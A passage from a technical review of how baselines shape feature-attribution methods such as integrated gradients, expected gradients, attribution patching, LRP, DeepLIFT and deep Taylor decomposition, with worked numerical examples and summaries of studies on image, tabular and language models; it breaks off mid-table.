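Averaging over baselines can also hide disagreement between them. In the worked example, the baselines (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) gave x2 attributions of −1, 0 and 1. With equal weights, these average to 0, while the attributions for x1 average to (7 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 6.67. A reader who saw only these averages would think that x2 has no effect on the output.

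In *Integrated Gradients in Finance*, a university poster, Chen and Chen report that averaging over several reasonable baselines made their explanations of a network's asset-return forecasts more stable. But this is not quite evidence that the explanations were better, because averaging over several poor baselines also tends to give more stable explanations than using any one of them.

Drawing only a few baselines adds noise, which matters most when researchers average absolute attributions over many cases. The errors tend to cancel in an average of signed attributions, but taking absolute values makes an attribution that should be zero always come out positive, so the feature looks more important than it is. Hentschel therefore estimates each attribution precisely before taking its absolute value.

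### Giving better baselines more weight

Tran and colleagues object that expected gradients counts bad baselines as much as good ones. Their method scores every baseline separately for each image:

1. Compute integrated gradients from that baseline.
2. Remove pixels in order of attribution until the network's score for the class has fallen to half.
3. Count the removed pixels, D_k for baseline k, and give the baseline a weight w_k proportional to 1/D_k.

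A baseline that needs half as many removals gets twice the weight. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the method computes

WG_i(x) = Σ_k w_k × IG_i(x, b_k)

They compared this with expected gradients on six image networks, using five to ten baselines per image. Their main measure was a deletion test, where lower scores are better. The weights lowered the score by 24% to 35%, for example from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet50. A second measure, the overlap between the highest attributions and the labelled outline of the object, improved by 10% to 17%.

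The deletion result is close to circular, because the method picks its baselines with one deletion test and is evaluated with another. The overlap result is better evidence, since the method doesn't use the object outlines to set its weights. But attributions that fall on the object score well on overlap even if the network relied on the background.

Step 2 also needs values to replace the removed pixels, such as zeros, so the method requires choosing a baseline before it can produce one. Each image has its own weights and therefore its own baseline, so two photographs of goldfinches with the same score can have different totals to divide among their pixels.

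### Starting from a neutral prediction

Hentschel begins with the output instead. For him, the basic question is why a model predicted this value rather than the one it would give without any information about the case, which he calls the neutral prediction, f0. For a model of house prices, f0 is the average price, and for a classifier, it is the share of each class in the data.

Usually many inputs receive the neutral prediction. In his example f0 is 2, and the inputs for which (x1 − 1)² + x2 = 2 form a parabola. His method, canonical integrated gradients, averages integrated gradients over real cases on or near this curve. Each observed case j gets a preliminary weight that shrinks as its prediction moves away from f0:

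weight of case j ∝ exp(−½ × (r_j / τ)²), where r_j = F(x_j) − f0

The number τ sets how close a prediction must be to f0 to count as neutral. Hentschel suggests setting τ to a low percentile, such as the fifth, of the gaps between the predictions and f0. A correction to the weights then makes the average prediction exactly f0, so the attributions add up to F(x) − f0.

For this function, integrated gradients assigns (x1 − 1)² − (b1 − 1)² to x1 and x2 − b2 to x2. With Hentschel's averages for each set of baselines, we can explain the input (3, 0.3), where F = 4.3:

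| Baseline | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input, (0, 0) | 3.00 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| All the data (expected gradients) | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| Cases with a neutral prediction | 2.44 | −0.14 | 2.30 |

The last two rows divide the same total but give x2 attributions of opposite sign. A value of 0.3 is above the population average of 0, so expected gradients gives x2 a positive attribution. Among cases with a neutral prediction, however, x2 averages about 0.44, so 0.3 is low by comparison. The average is higher there because most of these cases have x1 near 0, where the square is about 1, so x2 must be near 1 for the output to reach 2.

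The neutral cases also vary less than the whole population, so in this example expected gradients needs almost four times as many baselines to reach the same precision. Hentschel designed the example to make the baseline matter. On images of handwritten digits, the reasonable distributions of baselines gave largely similar attributions in aggregate, though not for individual predictions, and an all-black image gave sharply different attributions. On house prices, where the model was nearly linear, all reasonable baselines gave broadly similar attributions.

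The strongest objection to neutral baselines is that a neutral output does not imply neutral features. An applicant with a high income and heavy debts may get the same average risk score as one with a modest income and no debts. The method compares everyone with a mixture of such people. The mixture also depends on the model, so two banks with identical customers but different models would explain their decisions by comparing applicants with different populations.

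A classifier with many classes poses a further problem, because a neutral case must be close to neutral for every class at once. Hentschel acknowledges that the method is less able to concentrate on near-neutral cases when there are more outputs. The problem would be severe for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Hentschel allows for questions other than his own. For example, to explain why a bank rejected an application instead of accepting it, he would use accepted applications as baselines. A companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), applies the same principle to Shapley values.

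### A path between predictions

*FRInGe* also defines "no information" by the output, but it doesn't use observed cases. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method moves from the network's actual prediction towards this reference along the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao distance, which reflects how easily one could use data to tell two distributions apart.

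To compute this route, we take the square root of every probability. The square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. The route is the shortest arc on the sphere, and squaring the coordinates of any point along the arc gives probabilities again. For two classes, the halfway point between 99% and 50% is about 82%, compared with 74.5% on a straight line.

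The gradients still have to be computed at actual inputs, so the algorithm starts at the original image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to move the network's prediction to the next point on the route. It keeps each adjustment small and spatially smooth, because speckle that a person would not notice can also change the prediction. Each pixel's attribution is its gradient multiplied by its change in value, summed over all the steps.

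On six ImageNet networks, *FRInGe*'s clearest gain was in magnitude-aligned scoring, which checks whether the sizes of the attributions, as well as their order, match the changes in the network's confidence as pixels are restored. On ResNet-18, *FRInGe* scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.577 for BlurIG, which follows a path of progressively blurred images.

BlurIG did better on standard insertion and deletion tests, which measure only the order of the pixels. The paper notes that these tests also blurred the image, which may have favoured BlurIG. Part of the method's improvement comes from how the algorithm changes the pixels rather than from the new reference, since versions without the smoothing scored worse.

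The path can also stop before the prediction is uniform. The attributions then add up to the class score at the original image minus the score at the image where the path stopped. That final image is effectively the baseline, and it depends on the settings for smoothing and step size.

A uniform prediction can be informative. If one in 1,000 card payments is fraudulent, a 50% probability of fraud is 500 times the usual rate. Hentschel's neutral prediction would be 0.1%. The two definitions of neutral agree when all classes are equally common, but they can lead to very different explanations for rare events. The paper does allow other reference predictions where knowledge of the field suggests one.

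### A realistic contrast

People who ask why something happened often have a particular alternative in mind. For example, physicists searching for a new particle want to know how a promising collision differs from the ordinary ones that vastly outnumber it. Bardhan and colleagues simulated such a search at the Large Hadron Collider and trained a network to separate collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary background event.

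They explained 5,000 of the heavy-quark collisions using three baselines: all zeros, an average over 200 background events, and the same average weighted by how often each kind of event occurs. The total momentum perpendicular to the beam ranked first with all three. The jet masses, which hardly separate the two classes, also ranked high with the all-zero baseline and the unweighted average, but much lower with the weighted average.

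To compare the rankings, they trained new networks on only the top few features from each. Networks that used the rankings from the background averages were more accurate until they had about 15 features, after which the choice of ranking made little difference. This test needs no filler value for removed features, but it measures which features are useful to a new network, which may not be the ones that the original network used. An ablation test on the original network showed no clear pattern, probably because many features carried overlapping information.

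A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline receives zero attribution, so Bardhan and colleagues average over many background events instead of picking one. The more serious objection is that somebody has to choose what the input is compared with. A bank could compare a rejected applicant with an accepted one from the same postcode, and the postcode's attribution would be zero however strongly the model relied on it.

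No baseline suits every question. If the person asking has an alternative in mind, the baseline should represent it, preferably through many real cases. Without one, cases with a neutral prediction seem a better default for tabular data than zeros or averages, because the total that the attributions divide is then easy to state. This preference is based more on argument than on tests. For photographs, the evidence does not yet favour any one default.

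### Text has no word for "nothing"

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients works on the embeddings, because there is nothing halfway between two words. A token's attribution is usually the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. The baseline has to be an embedding too, and the usual options all have problems:

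- A list of zeros corresponds to no token, so the model has never learned to treat it as missing text.
- Padding is a filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. The software normally tells the model to ignore it, so training teaches the model little about what its embedding means. Some models also use it for another purpose. In Qwen2.5, padding and the end of a text share one token, so a padding baseline looks like a row of endings.
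- A mask token stands for a hidden word, but it only means that to a model trained with hidden words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attribution based on removing tokens is valid only if the model has been trained on inputs with tokens missing. Otherwise, the change in output partly reflects how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs, which the paper says include zeros, random tokens and arbitrary masks.

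An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. None of those tokens is ever missing during training, so the model never learns how to handle a missing one. A masked-diffusion language model learns to restore tokens hidden behind a mask. Training picks a level t between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. The model is therefore trained on texts with a few, many or all of their tokens masked, and it learns to treat the mask as a position without information.

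Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters. They define the attribution of token i to an output word as

attribution of token i = score of the word for the full text − score of the word with token i masked

A mask token that the model was trained with is not necessarily a neutral baseline. The model can predict a hidden word from its context, so the attribution measures what the word adds to that prediction. In "the Eiffel Tower in Paris", masking "Eiffel" may change little because the model can predict it from "Paris". Shrikumar and colleagues found the same problem with deleting one feature at a time.

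A trained mask token also helps integrated gradients less than it helps removal-based explanations. The model is trained on both the mask and the word, but not on the blends of their embeddings on the line between them. The mask is therefore a sound baseline, but integrated gradients still evaluates the model on unfamiliar inputs along the path.

### Does integrated gradients work on language models?

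Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compared integrated gradients with other methods on six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One task was to predict the last word of a passage, which required the context of the whole passage, and the other was to finish an English translation of a German text. They replaced the embeddings of the tokens with the highest attributions with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

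Their own methods use gradients at the actual text, with no baseline. One of them, Fisher Scope, ranks tokens by how much a tiny change in each could shift the model's whole distribution over next words. The best of their methods significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Integrated gradients, with an all-zero baseline and 20 steps, won only on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

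Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of integrated gradients partly to the start of the path, where all embeddings are close to zero. They see distortions there from attention sinks, which are tokens, often at the start of the text, that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The method gives gradients from this part of the path the same weight as those near the real text, where the model makes its prediction.

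They also repeated the test with padding in place of zeros as the filler for removed tokens. These are some of their results, where a larger number means a larger fall and therefore a better method:

| Model and task | Filler | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, last word | zeros | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, last word | padding | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
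| Gemma-3 1B, last word | zeros | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, last word | padding | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | zeros | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | padding | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

On LLaMA-3.2 3B, integrated gradients did worse than the other methods whether removed tokens were replaced with zeros or padding. On the two Gemma models, the result depended on which was used. On Gemma-3 1B, integrated gradients scored less than half as much as the other methods with zeros, but the same with padding. Its only win, on Gemma-3 4B with zeros, disappeared with padding. The padding test may not be sensitive enough to tell the methods apart on Gemma-3 1B, since removing random tokens already scored 0.63.

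Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, came to a more favourable view. They use attributions to steer a model, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activations to make its answers more truthful, for example. For each example, they have a preferred answer and an unwanted one, and they explain the difference between the two:

f(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(unwanted answer | x)

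They apply integrated gradients to f with only five steps and a baseline of zero or mask embeddings. Then they replace the three tokens with the highest positive attributions, and separately the three with the most negative ones, and record how the activations change. They extract the main direction of these changes from 50 examples and use it for steering. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a truthfulness test by 13.22%. They report that integrated gradients worked better for this than the other attribution methods they tried.

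The baseline probably does not explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues used zeros, and Nguyen and colleagues used zeros or mask embeddings. A mask embedding would not help much with an ordinary next-token model such as Llama, which has no embedding trained to represent a missing token.

The tasks and the measures of success differ far more. Nguyen and colleagues explain a preference between two whole answers, and anything that affects both equally cancels out in the difference. For example, an attention sink that raises both probabilities by the same factor leaves f unchanged. Steering also needs only a few useful tokens from each example, and combining 50 examples can hide errors in individual ones. The removal test of Liu and colleagues scores each text's ranking separately.

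Nguyen and colleagues also used larger models and a different set of comparison methods, which did not include Fisher Scope. Neither study varies the task, the baseline and the measure separately, so the cause of the different results remains unknown. The results are compatible if integrated gradients finds useful tokens on average but ranks them poorly in many individual texts.

### Baselines inside the network

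Researchers who study how a model works also attribute its output to activations, the numbers that units inside the network pass on to later layers. The same formulas apply if we treat the later layers as a function M of the activations a. The output being explained could be the difference between two words' scores. The baseline is another list of activations, a′, for which there are three common choices.

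Zero means "inactive" for a ReLU, but other units may never be near zero in normal use. Replacing a unit's activation with its mean over many texts keeps what the unit always contributes and removes what is specific to this text. A contrasting prompt gives an even more specific baseline. To study how a model recalls that the capital of France is Paris, we could take the baseline from the same sentence about Italy. Units that respond to the country will have different activations in the two prompts. A unit that responds to the request for a capital will have the same activation in both, so its attribution will be zero even though the answer depends on it.

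The direct way to measure a unit's effect is activation patching. We run the model on one prompt, replace the unit's activation with its value from the other prompt and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slopes:

attribution of unit i = (a_i − a′_i) × ∂M/∂a_i, with the slope taken at a

This is gradient × input with the difference from the baseline in place of the input. The integrated-gradients variant replaces the single slope with an average over m points between the two sets of activations:

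attribution of unit i = (a_i − a′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂M/∂a_i (a′ + (k/m)(a − a′)), for k = 1, …, m

Suppose x1 and x2 in the worked example are activations, with values (2, 1) on the prompt being explained and (0, 2) on the contrasting prompt. The output is 10 on the first prompt and 0 on the second.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, slopes at the explained prompt | 8 | 0 | 8 |
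| Attribution patching, slopes at the contrasting prompt | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The first two rows exactly match two patching experiments. If we put the contrasting values into the explained prompt one at a time, the output falls by 8 for x1 and by 0 for x2. If we put the explained values into the contrasting prompt one at a time, it rises by 10 for x1 and by 2 for x2. The match is exact only because f is linear in each feature. In a real network the slope can change between the two values, and attribution patching can then miss a large effect, as gradient × input can. Integrated gradients divides the full change of 10 between x1 and x2, so it doesn't estimate the result of either experiment.

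When we compute attributions for several layers, we also have to decide where to draw the straight line. If we draw it between the activations of one layer, the attributions for that layer are complete, but we need a separate set of runs for each layer. If we draw it between the embeddings of the two prompts, one set of runs gives slopes for all layers. The activations then follow a curve between their two values, so multiplying their total change by their average slope no longer guarantees completeness.

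### Why the choice of coordinates favours integrated gradients

Income and age are separate quantities that people understand, but the individual numbers in a layer often aren't. A network could store two numbers directly, or it could store their average and half their difference, and the next layer could recover the originals by adding and subtracting. The attribution of a third unit should not depend on which pair the network stores.

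Suppose an output is M = a1 × a2 × a3, and each activation goes from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until all three have switched, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. We can also describe a2 and a3 by their average u, which goes from 0 to 1, and half their difference v, which stays at 0. The output is then a1 × (u² − v²). Only a1 and u switch, and the output stays at 0 until both have, so a1 now has a Shapley value of 1/2, even though the new description changes neither the output nor a1.

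Integrated gradients gives a1 the same attribution in both cases. The slope for a1 along the line is α², which averages 1/3. With the new description, u gets 2/3, the sum of the earlier attributions to a2 and a3.

A straight path between two endpoints stays straight under any change of description that uses only weighted sums, so the choice of path does not depend on the description. If the path may depend only on its endpoints, the straight line is the only path with this property. For any point off the line, some change of description keeps both endpoints fixed but moves that point, so a path through it would depend on the description. Attribution patching is also independent of the description, because it uses the slope at an endpoint, but it is not complete.

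The argument takes both endpoints as given, so it does not identify the right baseline. It also covers only weighted sums. If we replace an activation with its logarithm, a straight line in one description becomes a curve in the other.

### What authors should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Under this checklist, researchers who use a zero baseline should also state whether they standardised the features. If they use a distribution of baselines, they should report which data it came from, how many samples they drew and how they weighted them. For text, they should give the exact filler embedding and say whether it was masked. For activations, they should give the contrasting prompt and say where they computed the gradients.

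Reporting the network's output at both the baseline and the input is also useful, because readers can then check whether the published attributions add up to the difference.

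## Which baseline do layer-by-layer decompositions use?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value back through the network, layer by layer, to the input features. It has no baseline setting, but a baseline still enters the calculation through the rule that divides each neuron's value among its inputs.

### How LRP passes the output back

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. They called the amount at each neuron its relevance. The calculation has four steps:

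1. Run the network on the input and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Give the explained output neuron a relevance equal to its own value, and every other output neuron a relevance of zero.
3. Divide the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Add up what each neuron receives from all the neurons that it feeds, and repeat the division one layer down.

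The contribution of neuron i to neuron j is its activation times the connecting weight, z_ij = x_i × w_ij. The basic rule is then

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. If they contribute 3 and −1, they receive 12 and −4. The ratios add up to 1 in both cases, so the total stays at 8, a property called conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as a ReLU because the function has only one input.

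The basic rule compares the inputs of every neuron with zero, in the hidden layers as well as the first one. This baseline is implicit in z_ij = x_i × w_ij, the amount by which the neuron's weighted sum would change if x_i went to zero. A comparison with some other value b_i would use (x_i − b_i) × w_ij instead. Feeding the network an all-zero input can give hidden neurons a different baseline. A hidden neuron with a bias of 2 (a constant added to its weighted sum) would then output 2, but the basic rule still measures its contribution to the next layer from zero.

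### DeepLIFT subtracts a baseline that the user chooses

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, makes the comparison explicit. It runs the network twice, once on the input and once on a chosen baseline, and records both sets of activations. It starts from the difference between the two outputs and divides it at each neuron in proportion to the change in each contribution:

R_i = Σ_j ((z_ij − z̄_ij) / Σ_k (z_kj − z̄_kj)) × R_j

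Here z̄_ij is the contribution in the baseline run. A neuron's bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels.

The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT give x different scores for the saturated function from earlier, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0 and F is 1. The basic LRP rule assigns the whole output to the constant 1 because the ReLU contributes nothing, so x gets 0. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 assigns x a score of 1, because moving from x = 0 to x = 2 lowers the ReLU's output from 1 to 0 and raises F by 1.

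Ancona and colleagues show that both methods amount to gradient × input with a different slope at each nonlinearity. For a nonlinearity f that receives z now and z̄ in the baseline run:

- Gradient × input uses the slope f′(z).
- LRP uses f(z)/z.
- DeepLIFT uses (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) and multiplies by x_i − b_i instead of x_i.

The DeepLIFT ratio is the average slope of the activation function f between its baseline input and its actual input. DeepLIFT therefore approximates integrated gradients in a single backward pass, and the two usually agreed closely in tests by Ancona et al. (2018). They stop agreeing when a network multiplies activations together, as in the paper's example, ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2). At (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the paper's form of DeepLIFT gives 1 to each feature, so the attributions add up to 2 instead of 1.

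### When LRP equals gradient × input

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which is exactly its slope. The proof of Ancona and colleagues that LRP then equals gradient × input rests on four conditions:

- Every nonlinearity is a ReLU.
- The bias b_j is in the denominator, which becomes Σ_k z_kj + b_j. The bias then takes a share of the relevance, and no feature receives that share.
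- The stabiliser, a small number ε that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, is small enough to neglect.
- No layer multiplies activations together.

The first result allows the network to have biases, but a second result in the same paper does not. It shows that LRP equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline if the network has no additive biases and every nonlinearity outputs 0 for an input of 0, as ReLU and tanh do. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output and leaves the slopes unchanged. The slopes are therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients from zero also gives the same answer.

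With biases, the methods separate, and the treatment of the bias matters a lot. These are two neurons with a single input x, where the relevance equals the output:

| Neuron | Output | LRP, bias in the denominator | LRP, bias left out | DeepLIFT from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11 | 1 | x gets 11, bias gets −10 | x gets 1 | x gets 1 |
| ReLU(x + 9) at x = 1 | 10 | x gets 1, bias gets 9 | x gets 10 | x gets 1 |

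Raising x from 0 changes the output by 1 in both rows, and only DeepLIFT attributes 1 to x both times. Including the bias gives 11 in the first row, which is too high. Leaving it out makes the attribution equal the output, so the second row's attribution includes 9 that the neuron would output even at x = 0. "LRP uses a zero baseline" therefore describes how LRP measures contributions at each neuron, but does not guarantee that the attributions describe the change from an all-zero input.

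Ancona and colleagues argue that zero is a reasonable baseline because networks often output something close to zero for an all-zero input, even when they have biases. They also call the choice arbitrary.

### Two inputs that nearly cancel

Dividing by a sum causes trouble when the terms nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron, whose value is then 0.1, and suppose its relevance is 1. Three common rules treat it very differently:

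- The basic rule divides by 0.1 and passes back 50 and −49. The sum is 1, as conservation requires, but each number is about fifty times the relevance that arrived.
- A stabiliser of 0.1 doubles the denominator to 0.2, so the inputs get 25 and −24.5. These add up to 0.5, and the other half of the relevance is lost.
- A rule that keeps only positive contributions divides 5 by 5 and passes back 1 and 0.

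The stabiliser absorbs little relevance when the inputs' contributions have the same sign. If the contributions added up to 5 instead of 0.1, the same stabiliser would absorb only 2% of the relevance.

The huge ratios of the basic rule are often harmless. In a network that meets the four conditions above, a neuron's relevance is its activation times c, the slope of the explained output with respect to that neuron. The first input therefore receives (5 / 0.1) × 0.1c = 5c. The small activation cancels, so the attributions don't explode as it approaches zero. With a slope of 1, the neuron would have a relevance of 0.1 and would pass back 5 and −4.9. A relevance of 1 would mean a slope of 10, and the neuron would pass back 50 and −49. Gradient × input gives the same values, which are large because the output is very sensitive to this neuron.

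The ratios distort the attributions when the activation shrinks but the relevance stays large. This can happen when a nonlinearity has a nonzero output for an input of zero. For example, a sigmoid outputs 0.525 for an input of 0.1, so with c = 1 the two inputs would receive about 26 and −26, whereas gradient × input gives 1.25 and −1.22. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus units because the values were concentrated on a few features.

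Leaving out the bias has the same effect. Suppose our neuron feeds one other neuron, which adds a bias of 0.9 to the 0.1 and outputs 1. If the rule ignores the bias, all the relevance of 1 goes to our neuron, and its inputs get 50 and −49. If the rule instead assigns 0.9 to the bias, our neuron gets 0.1 and its inputs get 5 and −4.9. The problem also occurs in large current models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses LRP to score the tokens a model relies on, warns that denominators in deep networks can approach zero and make the relevance unstable.

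A slight change in the inputs can also remove this neuron from the explanation. If the contributions were 4.9 and −5, the ReLU would output 0 and pass no attribution back. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron for heart attack risk, ReLU(0.9x1 − x2), where x1 stands for chest pain and x2 for pain that gets worse with breathing. If a patient has both symptoms, the neuron outputs 0, and gradient-based methods give both symptoms an attribution of 0. But the second symptom mattered, since without it the output would be 0.9.

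In the fully connected networks that Dejl and colleagues analysed, gradient-based methods neglect conflicts of this kind in an average of 49% of neurons. This is a share of neurons, so it doesn't measure how much the final attributions would change. Their own method keeps separate scores for positive and negative influences.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and its root points

The three rules may look like numerical tricks, but each one can also be read as a choice of baseline. The reading comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that researchers have often used to justify LRP. It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates a function at x from its value and slopes at a nearby point x̃:

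f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i)

If f(x̃) = 0, the sum accounts for the whole output, and each term can serve as an attribution. The point x̃, called the root point, acts as the baseline. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), which introduced the method, calls the root point the one free choice in such an expansion. For a photograph, a good root point is an image from which the object has disappeared.

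Such an image is hard to find for a whole network. The nearest input with an output of zero may also differ from the photograph only by changes too small to interpret. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore finds a root point for one neuron at a time. It starts at the neuron's actual inputs and moves them in some direction v until the neuron's output reaches zero. The share of input i in the relevance is then

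w_i v_i / Σ_k w_k v_k

Every direction v gives a different root point and hence a different rule. Let the inputs of our neuron be 5 and 4.9, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Its output is zero wherever the two inputs are equal, so there are infinitely many root points to choose from:

| Rule | Point of comparison | Output there | First input gets | Second input gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 0 | 50 | −49 |
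| Basic with a stabiliser of 0.1 | (2.5, 2.45) | 0.05 | 25 | −24.5 |
| γ-rule with γ = 1 | (4.80, 4.80) | 0 | 1.96 | −0.96 |
| Positive contributions only | (4.9, 4.9) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w²-rule | (4.95, 4.95) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The basic rule's baseline sets both inputs to zero. Adding the stabiliser puts the baseline halfway between the actual input and zero, where the neuron still outputs 0.05, so half the relevance is lost. The γ-rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing, so its baseline changes the first input more than the second. The positive-only rule lowers the first input to 4.9 and leaves the second unchanged, so the second receives no relevance. The w²-rule uses the nearest root point, which raises the second input slightly. The second input therefore gets a positive attribution, although its contribution to the neuron is negative.

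So the second input gets −49, 0 or 0.5 depending on the rule, and all three answers conserve the relevance. As Higgs and colleagues point out, LRP therefore has a separate reference for each neuron rather than a single reference input. Together, these references need not correspond to any input that the network could receive.

### What Sixt and Landgraf prove

A theory of root points would be more useful if it said which one to pick. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that it cannot. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region it is exactly linear. They prove three results about root points in such networks:

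1. The root points must lie in the same linear region as the input. Working layer by layer does not enlarge this region, although one of the reasons for doing so was to escape the noisy slopes of the full network.
2. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to the slope of the network times the difference between the input and its root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient × input.
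3. If the root points do move with the input, the rate at which they move enters the attributions of the layer below. Nothing in the theory restricts that rate, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

The first result follows because the expansion is exact only while the slopes stay the same, and they may be completely different in a neighbouring region. Even for one neuron, the slope at the basic rule's zero can differ from the slope at the input. For ReLU(x − 10), the slope is 1 at the input x = 11 and 0 at the supposed root point x = 0.

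Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the usual rules meet the requirement. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, drew 1,000 inputs and explicitly computed the root points of four rules. For every rule, some root points lay outside the region of the input. Some root points gave the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two cannot explain that output. This is a counterexample, but we cannot infer from such a small, untrained network how often the rules fail in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect the rules to do worse in larger networks, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

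These results undermine the justification for the rules, but an LRP map could still identify the right pixels, and tests could show that it does. However, an author can't justify a rule merely by deriving it from deep Taylor decomposition, because rival rules also follow from it.

### What happens when a rule discards opposing evidence

Another problem with the positive-only rule is that, in deep networks, relevance can end up in nearly the same places wherever it started. The rule never passes back a negative amount, so each layer only spreads the relevance over the layer below.

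Suppose two output neurons sit on top of a stack of layers with two neurons each. In each layer, the rule sends 60% of a neuron's relevance straight down and 40% to the other side. If we explain the first output, the split between left and right goes from 100:0 to 60:40, 52:48 and 50.4:49.6 in three layers. If we explain the second output, the splits are reversed and end at 49.6:50.4, so the two explanations are almost identical after three layers.

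Sixt and two colleagues proved in 2020 that products of such positive matrices converge in this way. Only the overall size of the map can then depend on the output, and rescaling the map for display usually removes that too.

Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects with 93.47% accuracy. An earlier study had found that the positive-only rule highlighted the right objects in this task particularly well. Sixt and Landgraf compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer and saw no visible difference. Changing the question did change the maps, because this network mixes the question into the image features early. The rule could therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network gave one answer rather than another.

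Mixing rules helps somewhat. In 2020, Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed using the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers of an image network and the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers. The resulting maps change with the explained class, but Sixt and Landgraf object that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

When a network predicts a quantity, evidence in both directions contributes to the output. A temperature forecast, for example, may be the net result of strong warming and strong cooling influences, and a rule that drops one side cannot describe it. Koenen and Wright found that propagating only positive relevance set every negative attribution to zero in their simulated data.

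### Advice from the Lorenz-63 review

Higgs and colleagues measured how far the rules diverge on the Lorenz-63 system. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead. Then they compared attributions for every pair of input and output at 500 points:

| LRP rule | Correlation with gradient × input, signs kept | Correlation of sizes only |
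|---|---|---|
| Basic rule with a stabiliser of 0.1, and γ-rule | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The high correlation in the first row is expected from the equivalence, since the network uses only ReLUs. The researchers illustrated the positive-only rule with maps that used it in a single layer and the stabilised basic rule everywhere else, but the maps still visibly favoured states in which the forecast variables were increasing. The researchers expect the divergence to grow with more complex models.

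A method without an explicit baseline still has an implicit one, which authors should report. Gradient × input has a built-in baseline of zero, so adding a constant to every input moves the data relative to that baseline. The next section describes an experiment that does this. In LRP, the propagation rule sets the reference, so authors should justify the rule they use in each layer.

Higgs and colleagues advise against rules that discard opposing evidence when the predicted quantity can be positive or negative. They accept the positive-only rule for a network that estimates radar reflectivity, because its output is never negative and its authors cared mainly about extreme values. I think the advice is sound, but it leaves open the choice among the remaining rules. Higgs and colleagues say that regression still lacks a theoretical basis for choosing one.

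### Attention splits relevance between two factors

The basic rule assumes that each layer adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, break this assumption in several places. The first is attention, which lets each token collect information from others. Its output for one token is a weighted sum:

output = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + … + p_n v_n

Here v_i is information from token i, and p_i is the attention that token i receives. The network computes the attention weights from the same text, so both factors in every term depend on the input.

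The worked example contains such a product. In f = 3x1 − 2x2 + x1x2 + 4 at (2, 1), the terms are 6, −2, 2 and 4, and the output is 10. The basic rule gives each term its own value, but it doesn't say how to divide the 2 between x1 and x2. There are at least three options:

| Treatment of x1x2 | x1 | x2 | Constant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input: the full 2 to each factor | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
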